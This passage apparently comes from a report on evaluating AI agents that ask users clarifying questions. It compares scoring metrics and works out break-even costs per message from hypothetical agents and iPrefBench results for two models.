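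HiL-Bench would rank D below C because Trinh and colleagues match a message that covers several missing facts to at most one of them. If each of D's four messages counted for one fact, its precision would be 4/4 and its recall 4/8, for an Ask-F1 of 0.67. C and E would score 1.00, and B would score 0.42. The rule would also change the run itself, because D would learn the time but not the party size and would have to send a second message, as C does, or guess. Pu and colleagues would probably flag D's compound message as a fault.

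The fairest score depends on the user. Someone in a meeting would rather unlock the phone once than twice. For someone already watching the screen, most of the work is deciding the time and the party size, which is the same with either agent.

### Putting a price on a message

The scores disagree partly because each formula implies a different cost for a message. That cost can instead be stated openly. Let a passed task be worth 1 to the user, and subtract a fixed price for each message. These are the totals over all ten tasks:

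| Price of a message | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.20 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.50 | 7.0 | −5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

D is best in every row, but the order of the others changes. B is better than A when the penalty per message is low and much worse when it is high. C falls behind A only when the penalty exceeds 0.375, which is C's figure for extra successes per message. That metric is therefore the break-even penalty, above which the user would do better with an agent that never asks. It is 0.10 for B and 0.75 for D.

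E breaks even with A only if the penalty per message is zero, because E's user answers eight messages and gets seven passed tasks, while A's user gets seven without answering any. E is therefore a poor choice for anyone picking an agent today, however good its questions are. UIQ's near-tie between B and E fits only users whose penalty per message is close to 3/22, or about 0.14. B is worth more than E below that value and less above it.

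The break-even price also depends on how often the agent passes by luck without a user. If every agent passed two bookings without a user instead of one, and the results with a user stayed the same, C's break-even price would fall from 0.375 to 0.25, and E's would become −0.125. UIQ, recall and precision wouldn't change for B, C, D or E, because those metrics don't use the run without a user.

### A break-even price from iPrefBench

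The experiment in which Ning and colleagues added a clarification phase before the task allows a similar calculation for real models. Dividing the gain in success by the increase in ask actions per task gives:

- Claude Sonnet 5: (53.8 − 39.2) / (1.37 − 0.24) = 14.6/1.13 ≈ 12.9 points per added ask action
- Qwen3.8-27B: (35.4 − 26.2) / (0.84 − 0.21) = 9.2/0.63 ≈ 14.6 points per added ask action

Over the 130 tasks, Sonnet passed 19 more and sent about 147 more messages, or nearly eight extra messages per extra success. Qwen passed 12 more and sent about 82 more messages, or nearly seven per extra success.

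These figures are break-even points for the phase as a whole. If a correctly finished task is worth ten minutes to the user, the phase is worthwhile for Sonnet as long as an added message takes less than about 78 seconds of the user's time, including the interruption. For Qwen, the limit is about 88 seconds. A user who can answer in 20 seconds is much better off with the phase, but one who loses two minutes to each message would be better off without it. This calculation applies Horvitz's weighing of error against interruption to a whole batch of questions.

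The limits are higher if failures cause extra harm. If a wrong booking also takes ten minutes to undo, turning a failure into a success is worth 20 minutes, and both limits double.

The difference between the two models is too small to be meaningful. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2 to 24 points per added ask action for Sonnet and about −3 to 32 for Qwen, which includes no benefit. Both sets used the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but hardly small enough to rank the models.

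### What the average hides

Sonnet's 12.9 points equal 0.129 successes per message on the imaginary test's scale, close to B's 0.10 and far below C's 0.375. An agent can score low by asking unnecessary questions, as B does, or by failing after good answers, as E does. With the added phase, Sonnet did both, since most of its requests were unnecessary and it still failed 46% of the tasks despite having asked about most of the ask-only facts.

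The choice of denominator can also reverse the comparison between the models. The published rates imply these counts:

| Extra successes divided by | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Added ask actions | 19/147 = 0.129 | 12/82 = 0.146 |
| Added information requests | 19/178 = 0.107 | 12/94 = 0.128 |
| Added ask-only facts asked about | 19/67 = 0.284 | 12/54 = 0.222 |

Qwen looks better per message and per request, but Sonnet looks better per useful fact. Sonnet's surplus questions dilute its average more.

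This matters for a user who, for example, counts each message as a loss of 0.20 successes. For that user, Sonnet's phase loses 147 × 0.20 = 29.4 and adds 19 successes, so it isn't worth having. If Sonnet had sent only the 67 useful requests, each in its own message, the loss would have been 13.4, and the phase would probably still have added about 19 successes. Based on the average, this user would reject all the questions, even though the problem was only the requests that weren't useful, which made up more than half of the total.

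The average also mixes two kinds of task. Only 76 of the 130 tasks require the agent to get a fact from the user, so questions on the other 54 should rarely help. Suppose Sonnet spread its added messages evenly across all 130 tasks, and all 19 extra successes came from the 76. Then about 86 messages would have produced those successes, at 22 points per message, and the other 61 would have produced none. The published averages don't show how the messages were spread.

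There is some evidence that agents can direct their questions to tasks where they need help. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per run on tasks that agents always failed without help, when its prompt described a user waiting to answer. It asked 0.22 per run on tasks that agents could complete without help, when the prompt described a very busy user. Both the task and the prompt changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the task alone affected the number of questions.

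The message count in iPrefBench may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which told the agent to write one short question for each unclear detail. That wording favours C's style over D's. If Sonnet had asked the same questions and received the same answers, but combined its questions into one message per task, it would have sent at most 130 messages, not counting later ones. That is at most 99 more than in the normal run, so the break-even penalty would have been at least 19 points.

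Finally, the phase also made the agent go through the user's history and look for open choices before it touched the phone, which could help even if nobody answered its questions. Qwen, unlike Sonnet, got more of the inferable facts right with the phase, although those facts were already in the history. If three of Qwen's 12 extra successes came from this closer reading, its questions added about 11 points each instead of 14.6.

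Changing the reasoning instructions alone can shift results. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on office tasks with four prompting methods, and its success rate without a user ranged from 28.4% to 33.8%. When a user was available, the model asked questions in 80% of runs with a method that made it plan explicitly, compared with 73% with the simplest method. However, having a user raised its success rate no more with explicit planning (6.0 points) than with the simplest method (6.5 points).

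As with LHAW, a control run in which the user always replies "I don't know" would separate the two effects. Subtracting the control run's success rate, instead of the normal run's, would measure the effect of the answers alone.
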